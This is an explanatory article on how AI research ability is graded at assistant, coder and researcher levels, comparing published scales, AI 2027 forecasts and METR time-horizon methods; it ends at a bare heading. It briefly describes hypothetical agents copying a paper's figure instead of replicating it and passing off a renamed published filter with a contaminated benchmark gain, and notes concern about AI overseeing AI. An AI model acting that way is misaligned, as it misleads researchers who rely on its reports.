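# Assistant, coder and researcher levels of AI research ability, and how models are placed at them

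## What research work consists of, and what the three levels say

The three levels of AI research ability, assistant, coder and researcher, describe how much of a research project a language model can carry out and how much a person still has to supply. A model at the assistant level completes conventional tasks, which have an established method, from an ordinary request. A model at the coder level completes unfamiliar work when a person supplies detailed steps and corrections. A model at the researcher level makes its own new and correct contribution, which may be small. The levels could apply to any science, but AI research matters most here because a model that can do it can help build its successor.

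### Models, agents, harnesses and benchmarks

A language model is a program that has learned patterns from a very large body of text and produces new text in reply to a user's input. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey of the field by an international group of experts, developers collect and clean the text, train the model on it for weeks or months, and then refine it with narrower examples and rewards for good answers. Cleaning includes filtering out duplicates, harmful pages and other text that developers do not want the model to learn from.

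On its own, a language model only answers prompts. An agent is a language model that works in a loop. It takes an action, such as running a program or opening a file, reads the result, and acts again. The software that makes this possible, by giving the model tools, memory and standing instructions, is called a harness, though some writers call it a scaffold. Claude Code, made by the AI company Anthropic, is a harness that can run different models.

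A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for scoring them. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* calls each attempt at a task a trial and the logic that scores it a grader. The grader can be a program, another model or a person. Programs work well for code, where a test either passes or fails, but less well for research, where experts may disagree about whether an answer is complete.

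An agent's output varies between runs, so a single trial is weak evidence of what it can do. An agent that succeeds at a task 75% of the time has about a 98% chance of succeeding at least once in three independent trials, but only a 42% chance of succeeding in all three. "The model can do this task" could mean that it succeeds at least once or that it succeeds every time, and anyone who places a model at a level has to choose between these standards.

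A score also depends on both the model and the harness. In *Act As a Real Researcher*, Wang, Lv and colleagues (2026) gave Claude Opus 4.7 82 small research tasks in three harnesses. It completed 68.3% of them in a very simple harness and 62.2% in Claude Code. That is a difference of five tasks, too few to support a firm conclusion, and *The Agentic Scientist* (2026), which covers 70 research campaigns on five tasks, reports no consistent difference between harnesses running the same model. Still, a result from one harness is weak evidence of how the model would perform in another.

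### Six phases of research, and one small project

Working out how much of a research project a model can do requires a list of the project's tasks. Economists who study automation use a database called O\*NET, which describes about 1,000 jobs across the American economy and the tasks in each. It is too coarse for this purpose, because one of the tasks it lists for computer scientists is to analyse problems and develop solutions involving hardware and software, which could be almost anything.

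Epoch AI's *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026) attempts a finer list. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, compiled more than sixty tasks done at leading AI companies and sorted them into six phases: decide, design, build, run, analyse and communicate. Each phase has its own inputs and outputs and breaks down further. "Run", for instance, covers monitoring training runs and fixing them when something goes wrong, keeping large clusters of machines working, and keeping public-facing models stable. Epoch AI split a task when two parts of it might plausibly be automated at very different times. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) already uses the six phases to sort the work of the company's own agents.

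An invented project illustrates each phase. A small team trains language models on web pages and suspects that many of the pages, such as near-empty shop listings, contribute nothing. The team wonders whether a new filter that removes them would give a better model.

Somebody first has to decide that the question is worth the computing time, which could go to another experiment, and then design the comparison. A good design trains two models of the same size with the same settings, one on filtered pages and one on unfiltered pages, and gives both the same amount of text without repeats. Otherwise, if the filter discards a third of the pages, the filtered model might train on less text or see the same pages more often, and the comparison would confuse the quality of the text with its quantity. A good design also fixes beforehand which benchmarks count and how large a gain would be convincing.

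Building means writing the program that scores each page and drops the poor ones, and producing the two datasets. Running means training both models, watching for crashes, and testing both on the benchmarks. Suppose the filtered model scores one point higher. Two training runs on identical data can differ by that much by chance, so the team begins its analysis by repeating the runs. It also reads a sample of the discarded pages and checks whether the filter happened to keep pages that resemble the benchmark's questions, which would raise the score without making the model better. Communicating, the last step, means writing up the result, answering colleagues who doubt it, and recommending that the company adopt the filter or drop it. Real projects repeat these steps several times, because puzzling results send people back to the design.

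These phases differ in how much time they take and how hard they are to automate. For *Automation of AI R&D*, Owen (2024) interviewed eight AI researchers and engineers, who thought coding, debugging and monitoring runs would be easier to automate than choosing a research direction or interpreting results. They spent relatively little time on high-level planning, but a project's productivity depended on it. One test suggested in the interviews, similar to the filter project, is to repeatedly improve an existing dataset to train a better model and judge the outcome by a measure chosen in advance.

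Two years later, in *ZGCM-1* (2026), a team that had built a model for mathematics and web search rated its own use of AI from 1 to 5. It gave experimentation and monitoring a 4, and the design of the model's architecture and learning algorithm a 2. The earlier interviews and these ratings are the opinions of a few practitioners, not direct measurements, and the team reached its ratings by consensus. Both suggest that the middle of a project is easier to hand over to AI than its beginning.

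### The three levels on the same project

At the assistant level, a team member types something like "run our standard evaluation on the new model and compare it with last week's". The agent finds and runs the evaluation program, then returns a table of scores. It may have to solve small problems on the way, such as fixing the path to a missing file, but the task is conventional because the team already knows how to do it and what a correct result looks like.

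Now suppose the team wants the filter itself, and nobody has built one of this kind before. A researcher writes a plan: score the pages with a small model using five specified features, discard the lowest third, keep the amount of text equal, and set aside 200 discarded pages for inspection. The agent writes and tests the program. The researcher sees from the discarded pages that the filter is removing useful tables of figures, and explains how to keep them. The agent makes the change and finishes the job. This is coder-level work. The name comes from programming, but the level also covers an agent that works out an unfamiliar proof from a person's sketch.

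Guidance is everything a person supplies beyond the goal, such as a plan, hints, corrections or a choice between results. An intervention is one act of guidance given after the model has started. In the example, the written plan and the remark about tables are both guidance, but only the remark is an intervention. A log that counted only interventions would therefore leave out most of what the researcher contributed.

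At the researcher level, the team supplies little more than a goal, perhaps "find a way to get a better model out of the same web pages". The agent studies the data, proposes a filter that nobody has tried, designs the comparison, runs it, rules out more ordinary explanations for the gain, and defends the result when colleagues question it. The gain can be small, but it has to be real, so one that came from pages resembling the benchmark's questions would not count. A filter that someone had already published would not count either. If the agent had listed twenty ideas and a person had picked the promising one, the person would have made one of the main decisions.

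The line between assistant and coder follows a weakness seen in practice. *AI for Auto-Research* (2026), a survey from May, reports that systems do well on structured tasks with clear feedback, and that performance drops most sharply when tasks become novel, underspecified or long. A detailed plan helps at least with underspecification. *Atria Dawn* (2026) describes a stage in the field's history with much the same division of work, in which models write modules, run experiments and read logs, while people break the problem into tasks, order the steps and choose the approach.

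Epoch AI's own ratings, which are easily confused with the three levels, measure how much of each of its tasks AI does. They run from 0, where AI adds nothing, to 5, where AI does the task from end to end with little or no human involvement. A 2 means that AI "assists" while a person drives and reviews everything, a 3 that AI does large pieces under close direction, and a 4 that it completes most of the task from a high-level request. An agent that reruns the standard evaluation unaided would earn a 4 or a 5 for that task, but would still have shown only the assistant level. The coder example looks like a 3, though on harder work. A high rating shows that people have handed a task over, but not that the task called for anything new.

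A level therefore describes a model in a given harness on a given kind of work. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Evolving Roles of LLMs in Scientific Innovation*, make the same point about their own categories, noting that one model can be an assistant in one setting and part of a system that acts as a scientist in another. A model might well reach the researcher level on data filters but still need a detailed plan to design a new architecture.

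### Other scales, other names

No agreed standard uses these three names, and no published paper appears to define assistant, coder and researcher together. The definitions above are working definitions. Several published scales use some of the same words, often with different meanings.

Wang and colleagues' scale is the closest to these three levels, with a research intern, a research assistant and a research scientist. Their research assistant, the middle level, makes "more independent research contributions", which goes well beyond rerunning an evaluation, so their intern is nearer to the assistant level here. For Zhang and colleagues, an assistant retrieves, answers and summarises while a person sets every goal and checks every output. Above it are a collaborator, which generates hypotheses, and a scientist. *Quo Vadis?* (2026) defines assistants as systems that only react to requests,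 but describes the boundary with agents as porous.

None of these scales has a level called "coder". *The Agentic Researcher* (Zimmer, Pelleriti and colleagues, 2026) has a similar level called Collaborator, at which the person decides what to do next and the agent decides how. At the level above, Research Associate, the agent works through a research plan for hours or days without waiting for a person between experiments. The person still provides the idea and steers the work, so an agent could work at that level for weeks without making a contribution of its own. *AutoResearch AI* (2026) uses numbers from 0 to 4 instead of job titles, and defines its levels by who controls the work, who carries it out and who has the authority to validate it. OpenAI uses "research intern" to mean a system that does well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled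 researcher a few days. That covers conventional tasks and may cover unfamiliar ones too, so the term alone isn't enough to place a system at a level.

### Why the placement matters

The most immediate use of the levels is in dividing work between people and agents. Noam Brown, a senior OpenAI researcher, told The Information in July 2026 that for most tasks he would choose the model GPT-5.6 over a human research intern. A team that agrees with him still has to know which tasks those are and how much checking they need. *The Agentic Scientist* describes the human share of the work shifting towards specifying the task, the evaluators and the standards that each stage must meet. Someone who mistakes a coder-level agent for a researcher-level one will put too little detail in the plan and trust the result too readily. The opposite mistake wastes the person's time on instructions the agent didn't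 need.

Credit depends on the same facts. If the team wrote the plan for the filter, the idea is the team's, however much of the code the agent wrote. If the agent proposed the filter, people must, for now, still establish that it is new. *Applying an Agentic Coding Tool for Improving Published Algorithm Implementations* (2026) leaves the human researcher responsible for making and defending any claim of novelty. Zimmer and colleagues instruct their agent to search the literature but warn that the search cannot guarantee its ideas are original.

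The things that are easiest to measure are not the ones forecasters care about. Many forecasters extend trends in computing power or in the time horizon, which is the length of task at which a model succeeds at a stated rate, usually half the time. Task length is measured by how long a skilled person would need. Epoch AI objects that such trends miss much of what researchers do, such as coordinating five projects with no clear criterion of success. A list of research tasks shows which part of the job a rise in a benchmark score concerns. But Epoch AI admits that future systems might make progress in ways that look nothing like human research, which a list drawn from human work would miss.

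The question is urgent because of safety. AI companies are pursuing recursive self-improvement, in which models design and build the next, more capable generation with little human intervention. Some people hope that such systems would find better ways to make AI follow human intentions. Fortune (2026) reports that many safety experts fear this work would not keep pace with the growth in other abilities. Several companies therefore tie safety measures to a model's ability to do AI research. Developers also increasingly use AI to oversee other AI, and according to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, human operators may struggle to understand and verify that oversight. When an agent reruns evaluations on request, a person still chooses the experiments and can refuse to run them. Once agents choose the experiments and judge the results, people have to add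 that check deliberately.

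## What a level ranks: novelty, guidance, autonomy or effect

The definitions of assistant, coder and researcher combine two variables, how new the task is and how much guidance a person gives, although the names suggest a ladder. A coder's tasks are unfamiliar, unlike an assistant's, and a person may give it more guidance. A researcher's tasks are also unfamiliar, but it works without that guidance.

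### A grid of novelty and guidance

| | Ordinary request or bare goal | Detailed steps and corrections |
|---|---|---|
| Conventional task | Assistant level | Below the assistant level |
| Unfamiliar task | Researcher level, if the result is new and correct | Coder level |

Zimmer and colleagues give the example of asking a coding agent to implement a learning rate scheduler with linear warmup. The learning rate controls how much a model changes at each step of training, and a warmup raises it gradually at the start. The method is standard, so the agent only has to fit it into the team's code. An agent that does this from the one-line request has shown assistant-level ability on this kind of task.

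Another agent might finish the scheduler only after a person has named the file to edit, written out the formula and pointed out two mistakes. The task is just as conventional, but this agent is below the assistant level because the person did most of the thinking.

The web-page filter that an agent built from a researcher's plan belongs in the coder cell. If the team had supplied only the goal, the same filter could have counted towards the researcher level, but not automatically, because "unfamiliar" covers more than "new". The grid has only two rows to represent many degrees of novelty, so a filter that the agent devised without help, but that someone had already published, would share a cell with a new one even though it would not be a contribution.

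### Whether the coder level is above the assistant level

One performance clearly beats another if the task was at least as new and the person gave no more guidance. By that rule, the researcher level ranks above the other two, and needing detailed help with conventional work ranks lowest. The assistant and coder levels can't be ranked against each other this way, because the coder-level agent did newer work but had more help.

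One can still reasonably argue for putting the coder level higher, because the detailed steps for a conventional task already exist in manuals, published papers and old code. An agent that can follow detailed steps on unfamiliar work shouldn't need a person to supply them for conventional work, provided it can find them itself.

That last condition may not hold, because an agent could be good at following plans for unfamiliar work and still fail a conventional task when nobody tells it where to look. In one of Wang and colleagues' tasks, the agent reviews a manuscript with fabricated data, in which the final decimal digits of the results are all identical. Checking a paper's data is conventional work, and the instructions ask for a low score if anything is seriously wrong. Most agents found smaller flaws but missed the digits. Of 16 combinations of model and harness, only Claude Opus 4.7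 in Claude Code noticed them, and the same model missed them in a different harness. A hint to compare the last digits would probably have helped several of the others find them, but it would also have counted as guidance.

The coder level is probably higher in most cases, but the definitions don't guarantee it. Anyone who uses the levels as an ordered scale has to test conventional work separately, instead of inferring that a model can do it from success on work that looks harder.

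The grid also does not distinguish the guidance an agent gets from the guidance it needs. If a cautious researcher writes a ten-step plan and the agent completes it, the researcher learns that the agent can follow the plan. To learn whether the agent needed the plan, someone has to run the task again with only the goal. The level depends on the least guidance with which the model succeeds reliably, but a record of a single project shows only how much guidance it received.

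### Capability, autonomy, quality and effect

Novelty and guidance together describe a capability, or what a model can do with a stated amount of help. Many similar-looking scales rank something else, such as autonomy or effect.

Autonomy is how much people let a system do alone. A manager can raise it in an afternoon by removing an approval step, without any change to the model, and a cautious laboratory may demand approval at every step from a system that would have done fine alone. *AutoResearch AI* ranks systems mainly by autonomy, with no suggestion that a higher level is better. It judges autonomy by four things:

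- which stages the system carries out itself, as opposed to merely speeding up
- who decides what to pursue, reject or stop
- whether the stages join into a complete loop
- who answers for mistakes

The same survey divides quality, or how good the output is, into novelty, validity, impact, reliability and provenance. Validity means that the conclusions follow from the methods and evidence, and provenance means that a later reader can trace where each claim came from. The survey calls the most common error in evaluation "authority borrowing", which is treating a system that does well on one of these as if it did well on all of them. A system that goes from an idea to a finished paper without stopping has shown considerable autonomy, but the paper may still be wrong.

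Effect is how much a system speeds up people's work. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, ranks AI systems this way in *A breakdown of AI capability levels focused on AI R&D labor acceleration* (2024). He defines a "3x AI" as one that is as useful to an AI company as having its employees run three times faster, compared with employees who have only the AI that was public in January 2023. The company may spend as much on running the AI as it does on salaries, and has perhaps six months to learn to use it.

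Greenblatt ranks by effect because the worry is about AI that greatly accelerates research, and because people disagree radically about how intelligent a given system is. The scale measures the speed of labour and leaves out the speed of progress, which also depends on computing power. A rough calculation connects the two. It assumes that software accounts for two fifths of AI progress. If labour becomes L times faster, and a share t of the gain is lost because experiments still have to wait for computers, then:

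overall speed-up = 2/5 × (1 + (L − 1) × (1 − t)) + 3/5

With L = 3 and t = 1/4, this gives 1.6, so tripling the speed of labour would make AI progress only about 60% faster. Greenblatt guesses 3.2 for a 10x AI, because he thinks computing power limits progress more as labour speeds up.

A commenter on the post pointed out a problem with the definition. Companies use older models to generate training data and to grade the answers of newer ones. If reasoning models could not have been trained without that, then the older models had arguably already more than doubled the value of the company's labour, which nobody had intended to claim. Greenblatt replied that only work employees would otherwise do should count. The commenter responded that the amended definition would also rate some AIs too low, such as one that was mediocre at employees' usual tasks but so good at mass-producing training exercises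 that progress sped up dramatically. Greenblatt suggested adding a second condition based on overall progress, but this would again make the rating depend partly on computing power, which the original definition had tried to exclude.

### The published scales compared

Wei, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *From AI for Science to Agentic Science*, define the "automated research assistant", the second of their four levels, with a formula. A person supplies a goal G and a set of tools, and the agent's policy π, its rule for choosing what to do, produces a finite series of actions:

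a₀, a₁, …, aₙ ~ π( · | G, tools)

When the series ends, control returns to the person. At the next level, the series has no fixed end, and the agent tries to gain as much information as possible about a set of hypotheses, which it can change as it goes. It gives less weight to information it would gain far in the future.

The formula for the research assistant has no term for the novelty of G. It fits both rerunning last week's evaluation and building an unfamiliar filter from a plan, so it covers both the assistant and the coder level. It also has a term for acting towards the goal but none for success.

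| Scale | What it mainly ranks | Boundaries |
|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues, S1 to S4 | Capability that a task calls for | S1: well-defined subtasks in established workflows, under human guidance. S2: several tools and components combined for a more complex goal. S3: a meaningful intellectual contribution with minimal guidance. S4: an open-ended, ambiguous problem that the agent must define itself. |
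| *AutoResearch AI*, L0 to L4 | Autonomy | L0: people do, check and decide everything. L1: AI helps with bounded tasks. L2: AI carries out substantial parts, and people verify and accept the results. L3: AI coordinates most of the work credibly without routine checks, and people handle exceptions. L4: ordinary research needs no person, though institutions may still oversee it. |
| Zimmer and colleagues, 0 to 4 | Autonomy | 0, Classical: no AI. 1, Consultant: answers specific questions. 2, Typist: writes code or text but doesn't run it. 3, Collaborator: implements, runs and revises one assigned task at a time. 4, Research Associate: runs experiment after experiment under a research plan, while a person steers and audits. |
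| Wei and colleagues, 1 to 4 | Autonomy, with some capability | 1: a specialised model makes predictions for a task that a person has set up. 2: an agent completes pre-defined stages towards a person's goal, then returns control. 3: an agent conducts the whole cycle of discovery with minimal intervention. 4: an agent invents new instruments, methods or conceptual frameworks. |
| Greenblatt, four levels | Effect, then capability | 3x and 10x: as useful as employees running 3 or 10 times faster. Top-human-Expert-Dominating AI: beats top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, at least twice as fast and at no more than five times the cost. Very generally superhuman AI: far better than people at virtually all of them. |

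Wang and colleagues' scale is the closest to the grid, since its wording includes both novelty and guidance. But between S2 and S3, tasks start to require an original contribution just as guidance drops to a minimum, so the scale has no coder level, meaning unfamiliar work done under detailed guidance. The labels also describe tasks rather than results. S3 and S4 make up 40% of the benchmark, yet every task has a reference solution, and nearly all the evaluations take less than ten minutes. An agent that passes an S3 task has reproduced something the task's writer already knew, which is good evidence of skill but not a new contribution.

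Autonomy scales can put the assistant, coder and researcher levels in one category. *AutoResearch AI* places The AI Scientist, a system that goes from ideas through experiments to drafted papers, at L2 alongside ordinary coding agents, because people still have to judge whether its output is valid and new. The researcher level allows people to check a finished result as thoroughly as they like, as long as they didn't make the main decisions that led to it. A system could therefore make a real discovery and still be placed at L2 because people had to check the result.

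Zimmer and colleagues' levels are even less like a rating of a model. A researcher may use several of them in one project, and a system at level 4 may pass small tasks to components at lower levels. Their agent's longest session without human intervention lasted more than 20 hours, but this shows little about how much guidance the agent needed, because in their method the researcher first supplies the question, the tools and any prior work, and approves a plan.

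The two surveys in the table place Google's AI co-scientist, which proposes and refines scientific hypotheses, at different levels. They need not disagree about anything the system did. *AutoResearch AI* gives it as an example of L2 because scientists still verify its proposals. Wei and colleagues place it at Level 3, the autonomous partner. They already expect people to evaluate discoveries critically at that level, so human checking doesn't count against it.

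Some scales combine so many things that a single number is hard to interpret. *Scaling Laws in Scientific Discovery with AI and Robot Scientists* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) defines levels from 0, with no AI, to 5, a "pioneer" that surpasses people. Level 3 requires skill like that of an undergraduate or master's student, as well as robots that can carry out physical experiments. Level 4 requires skill approaching that of a PhD or professor. Under a literal reading, a program that made an important discovery about language models could not rank above level 2 without a robot.

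### The superhuman coder and researcher of AI 2027

AI 2027, a scenario that a group of forecasters published in April 2025, describes AI taking over AI research within a few years. Two of its milestones, the superhuman coder and the superhuman AI researcher, have names similar to the coder and researcher levels but are much harder to reach.

*Takeoff Forecast* (Kokotajlo and Lifland, 2025) calls an AI system a superhuman coder if an AI company could use 5% of its computing power to run 30 times as many copies of the system as it has human researchers, and each copy would on average finish the coding tasks in AI research 30 times as fast as the company's best coder. A superhuman AI researcher meets the same conditions for the whole job of the best human researcher. The coder and researcher levels aren't defined by comparison with the best people and have no minimum speed or number of copies,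 so an agent could reach either one while being slower and more expensive than a graduate student.

"Coder" also has a different meaning in AI 2027. Kokotajlo and Lifland divide AI research into implementing experiments (programming, running and monitoring them) and selecting experiments (ideas, priorities and interpretation). Their superhuman coder does the implementing. It need not have research judgement, which the forecasters call research taste, although Lifland and Jurkovic (2025), in *Timelines Forecast*, expect the first superhuman coder to have at least as much as a median researcher at a leading company. The assistant, coder and researcher levels instead divide work by guidance, so an agent that reaches the coder level on a mathematical proof gives no evidence that it has reached AI 2027's milestone.

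By AI 2027's definitions, a superhuman coder cannot arrive after a superhuman AI researcher, because coding is part of AI research. Kokotajlo and Lifland gave a 15% chance that the first superhuman coder would already be a superhuman AI researcher or very close to one.

The milestones and the levels also depend on different skills. A system that replaces an entire staff has to do everything the staff does, so it qualifies only when its weakest important skill is good enough. The researcher level requires only a first contribution, which a model can make in its strongest area. A model could therefore reach the researcher level long before a superhuman AI researcher exists.

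Each milestone comes with an estimate of AI R&D acceleration, which is how much faster AI development goes with AI help than without it. The forecasters count only improvements in software. A multiplier of 5 means that a week with AI produces as much progress as five weeks without it. They estimated a multiplier of 5 for the superhuman coder and 25 for the superhuman AI researcher. They assumed that coding itself would become about 100 times faster, but that overall progress would speed up much less because the company would still have to wait for experiments to run and decide what to try next.

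*AI Futures Model*, published by the AI Futures Project in December 2025, relaxes the forecasters' earlier definitions. It puts more emphasis on an Automated Coder, which could replace a leading company's whole coding staff using 5% of the company's computing power. A superhuman AI researcher must meet that standard and also have research judgement equal to that of a team whose members are all as good as the top researcher. It no longer has to be 30 times faster or more numerous.

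By August 2026, the definition of an Automated Coder had come to depend on what a company would choose. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) describes it as an AI so useful that the leading company would rather fire its software engineers than stop using AI for coding. The forecasters now prefer to predict its arrival from an effect, how much AI speeds up engineers. They previously used the time horizon, but nobody knew what task length would correspond to replacing the whole staff.

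The simple version of the new method extrapolates the speed-up minus one, since a speed-up of one means no gain. Kokotajlo's median estimates were a starting speed-up of 2, a gain that doubles every five months, and a speed-up of 20 for the Automated Coder. The gain must therefore grow from 1 to 19, which takes a little over four doublings, or about 21 months. The starting value is uncertain. The evidence AI Futures Project lists includes a study by METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, which found speed-ups of 1.04 to 1.2, and a survey of Anthropic's staff, whose answers averaged 4. METR thought its figures were too low because people who expected AI to help were less likely to take part. Staff surveys probably overstate the speed-up.

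In November 2026 a new measurement of effect changed the forecasts again. METR estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, with a plausible range from 1.3 to 3 times, and guessed that AI caused most of the acceleration. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) now forecasts that a superhuman AI researcher will probably arrive in 2027 unless there is a substantial deliberate slowdown. METR's estimate is important evidence about the pace of AI development, but weaker evidence for placing a model at the researcher level, because a company could get such a speed-up from agents that carry out people's ideas very quickly.

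### A model that does everything alone, but badly

Suppose a team asks an agent to train a better model on the same web pages and leaves it alone for three days. The agent reads papers, chooses a data filter, writes the code, trains the models and delivers a polished report of a two-point gain on a benchmark. The team then discovers that the filter is a published one under a new name, and that the gain came from pages resembling the benchmark's questions.

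This is level 4, the top of Zimmer and colleagues' scale, because the agent started from a well-posed question and went from one experiment to the next without waiting for anyone. A bad result doesn't lower its level, since they warn that a level 4 agent may pursue an unproductive direction for too long, and that the researcher has to confirm that its results are correct and original.

*AutoResearch AI* would put the same agent at L2, two levels lower than its behaviour suggests. The survey notes that a workflow can look highly autonomous and still fail on quality, and it reserves L3 for systems whose results are credible without routine checks. This guards against overclaiming, but it makes a scale of control depend on quality as well. As a result, L2 contains both this agent and one that stops for approval after every file.

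The agent is hard to place on Wei and colleagues' levels. It went through the whole cycle of discovery, as at Level 3, but that level also requires novel and non-obvious hypotheses, and a renamed filter is neither. Level 2 doesn't fit well either, because a person supplies the hypothesis at that level.

Wang and colleagues' main score is all or nothing. The agent would get zero for this project if it were one of their tasks and a test caught the contaminated gain, however independently the agent had worked. On Greenblatt's scale, the run contributed nothing to acceleration and used up the time of whoever found the mistakes. But that scale covers a company's work as a whole, so the same model could still be a 3x AI if it saved enough time elsewhere.

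The run is not evidence that the model is at the researcher level, because the result was neither new nor correct. It also leaves unclear whether the model is at the coder or the assistant level, because the team tried neither a detailed plan nor a conventional request. If the team wrote a plan for a filter that really is new, including a step to remove pages resembling the benchmark, and the agent carried it out correctly, that would be evidence for the coder level.

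## The assistant level: completing conventional research tasks

A research task is conventional if it has an established method, a clear goal and a result that someone can check. The method is established if practitioners would broadly agree on how to proceed, though it may be laborious and the person asking may not know it. The goal is clear if two competent people reading the request would aim for the same thing. The result is checkable if someone can tell whether it is right without taking the agent's word for it.

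Rerunning last week's evaluation easily meets these conditions. Literature searches, replications and routine statistical analyses are just as common in research, but they meet the conditions only if the person words the request carefully.

### Hard cases for the definition

Suppose the team that wants a web-page filter asks an agent for papers since 2023 that use a small language model to score web pages before training. The agent can follow the established method of choosing search terms, querying several databases, applying the rule for inclusion, and following the references. The team can open each paper to confirm that it exists and fits the rule, but it cannot tell from the list whether any papers are missing. To estimate how many are missing, it can hold back ten relevant papers it already knows and count how many the agent finds. With that check, the search is a conventional task.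 Finding out whether anyone has had the team's idea before is not conventional, because the idea may have appeared in another field under another name, and the team cannot rule that out from a list of results.

Replicating a paper from its released code looks simpler, since the code supplies the method. The agent installs the program, obtains the data, runs the commands and compares the result with the published one. It may have to replace a library that no longer installs, which is ordinary repair work. If the paper reports 73.0% and the agent gets 71.8%, whether the replication succeeded depends on how much repeated runs vary, so the team has to set a tolerance beforehand. The team also needs the logs to check the result, because an agent could copy the figure from the paper. If the result falls outside the tolerance, the agent has still completed the replication, with a negative answer.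 Finding out why the numbers differ is often unfamiliar work, because the cause may be a mistake in one group's code that no manual covers.

For the statistical analysis, suppose two models answer the same 1,000 questions, and one gets 80% right and the other 78%. Only the higher-scoring model is right on 60 questions, and only the other is right on 40. The usual method, McNemar's test, uses just those 100 questions, since the rest don't distinguish the models. It gives a p-value of 0.046, meaning that two equally good models would produce a split at least this uneven about 4.6% of the time. An exact version of the test gives 0.057. An agent that wrongly compared the two percentages as if they came from separate samples would get 0.27.

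The arithmetic is right in each case, but only the first calculation makes the difference significant at the customary 0.05 cut-off. Forgetting the pairing is a mistake, while the choice between the two versions of McNemar's test is a matter of convention. The analysis is fully conventional only if the request or the team's habits settle that choice in advance. Whoever checks the result has to check which test the agent chose as well as the p-value.

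### How METR measures a time horizon

METR's time horizon is the best-known measure of how demanding a task a model can complete. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) introduced the method, which defines a task's length as the time a person takes to complete it. As METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains, agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, so an eight-hour horizon does not mean that an agent works alone for eight hours.

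Kwa and colleagues first assembled 170 tasks. The shortest take a person a few seconds, such as picking out the shell script from four file names. Fixing a bug in the input files of a molecular simulation takes nine minutes. Working out from examples how to convert data from one format to another, and writing a program to do it, takes 56 minutes. One of the eight-hour tasks is to modify a program that tests trading strategies so that it runs 30 times faster. Each task is a single piece of work that can't easily be divided. METR counts a thousand separate one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times.

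The researchers then recruited and timed professionals in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, who had about five years' experience on average and generally got the same instructions and tools as the agents. They made more than 800 attempts, which took 2,529 hours in total. A task's human time is the geometric mean of the times of successful attempts, which reduces the influence of one very slow person. If two people took two hours and eight hours, the geometric mean is √(2 × 8) = 4 hours, while the ordinary average is five. The researchers estimated the human time for 21 tasks that had no usable times.

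Next, each agent attempted every task about eight times, and a program scored the attempts. The researchers converted continuous scores to success or failure using a threshold based on human performance. On the eight-hour machine learning tasks, for example, an agent succeeded if it matched the average score of people who had worked for seven to nine hours.

Finally, they fitted a logistic curve for each agent, an S-shaped curve that relates its chance of success to the logarithm of human time:

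p = σ(β × (log h − log t)), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ)

Here p is the agent's chance of success and t is the task's human time. The fitting procedure finds the values of h and β that best match the agent's record. When t equals h, the expression in brackets is zero and p is one half, so h is the 50% time horizon. The slope β sets how quickly p falls as tasks get longer.

Take an agent with a 50% horizon of 8 hours and a slope of 0.7 per doubling, which means using logarithms to base 2. For the agent to succeed 80% of the time, σ(x) must equal 0.8, which requires x = ln 4, or about 1.39. Then:

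0.7 × log₂(8/t) = 1.39, so log₂(8/t) = 1.98, and t = 8 / 2^1.98 ≈ 2 hours

The 80% horizon is about a quarter of the 50% horizon. The same formula gives the agent's chance of success at other lengths.

| Human time for the task | Predicted success |
|---|---|
| 30 minutes | 94% |
| 1 hour | 89% |
| 2 hours | 80% |
| 4 hours | 67% |
| 8 hours | 50% |
| 16 hours | 33% |
| 32 hours | 20% |

For real models in 2025, the 80% horizon was four to six times shorter than the 50% horizon. This matters for the assistant level because a team that delegates routine work wants it done nearly every time. Extending the example to 99% success gives a horizon of five minutes, though that estimate depends heavily on whether the curve has the right shape that far out. METR does not report 99% horizons because it would need many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few broken ones could distort the result.

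A model's success rate can also vary widely among tasks of the same length. GPT-5 had a 50% horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. A team can therefore learn much more by running the model several times on its own recurring task than by looking up the task's length on the curve.

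The curve doesn't explain why longer tasks are harder. *Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler* (2026) applied METR's method to a public collection of mathematical programming problems and compared the resulting curve with one on which success decays exponentially with the time humans need. An agent would follow the exponential curve if it had the same small chance of making a fatal mistake in each minute's worth of work. Its 80% horizon would then always be 32% of its 50% horizon, or about 2.6 hours in the example. The two curves ranked models almost identically and gave similar horizons, so a good fit to either one is little evidence about the cause.

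### Current horizons

The 50% horizon rose from two seconds for GPT-2, released in 2019, to 110 minutes for OpenAI's o3 in 2025, doubling about every seven months. Kwa and colleagues attribute much of the growth to better reasoning, better tool use and better recovery from mistakes. In a sample of 31 failed runs by a GPT-4 model, 12 failed because the agent kept repeating an action that hadn't worked. Among 32 failed runs by o1, a later model, only two failed for that reason. Half of o1's failures came from giving up too early, although the tasks it failed were harder than those the GPT-4 model failed.

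*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated METR's measurements on 20 November. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR added tasks that it estimates would take people far longer than the original ones, as well as more open-ended tasks, and models remained weaker at work that called for judgement. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) puts the time horizon of recent models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, at about a working week, and the doubling time at about 3.6 months.

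At that rate, the horizon grows about tenfold a year, compared with a little over threefold at the earlier rate. In 2025 Kwa and colleagues extrapolated their trend and expected the horizon to reach one working month, or 167 hours, between mid-2028 and mid-2031. A horizon that starts at 40 hours in November 2026 and doubles every 3.6 months would reach that length in about seven and a half months, in mid-2027. If the 80% horizon is still four to six times shorter than the 50% horizon, it is now between seven and ten hours.

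Newer models have probably advanced further. METR (2026) judged Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 a substantial step above its predecessor, Fable 5.1, on tasks with checkable results. It based this mainly on the model's strong performance on a task about training a small language model faster, and on information that Anthropic supplied.

### EdgeBench and tasks of several days

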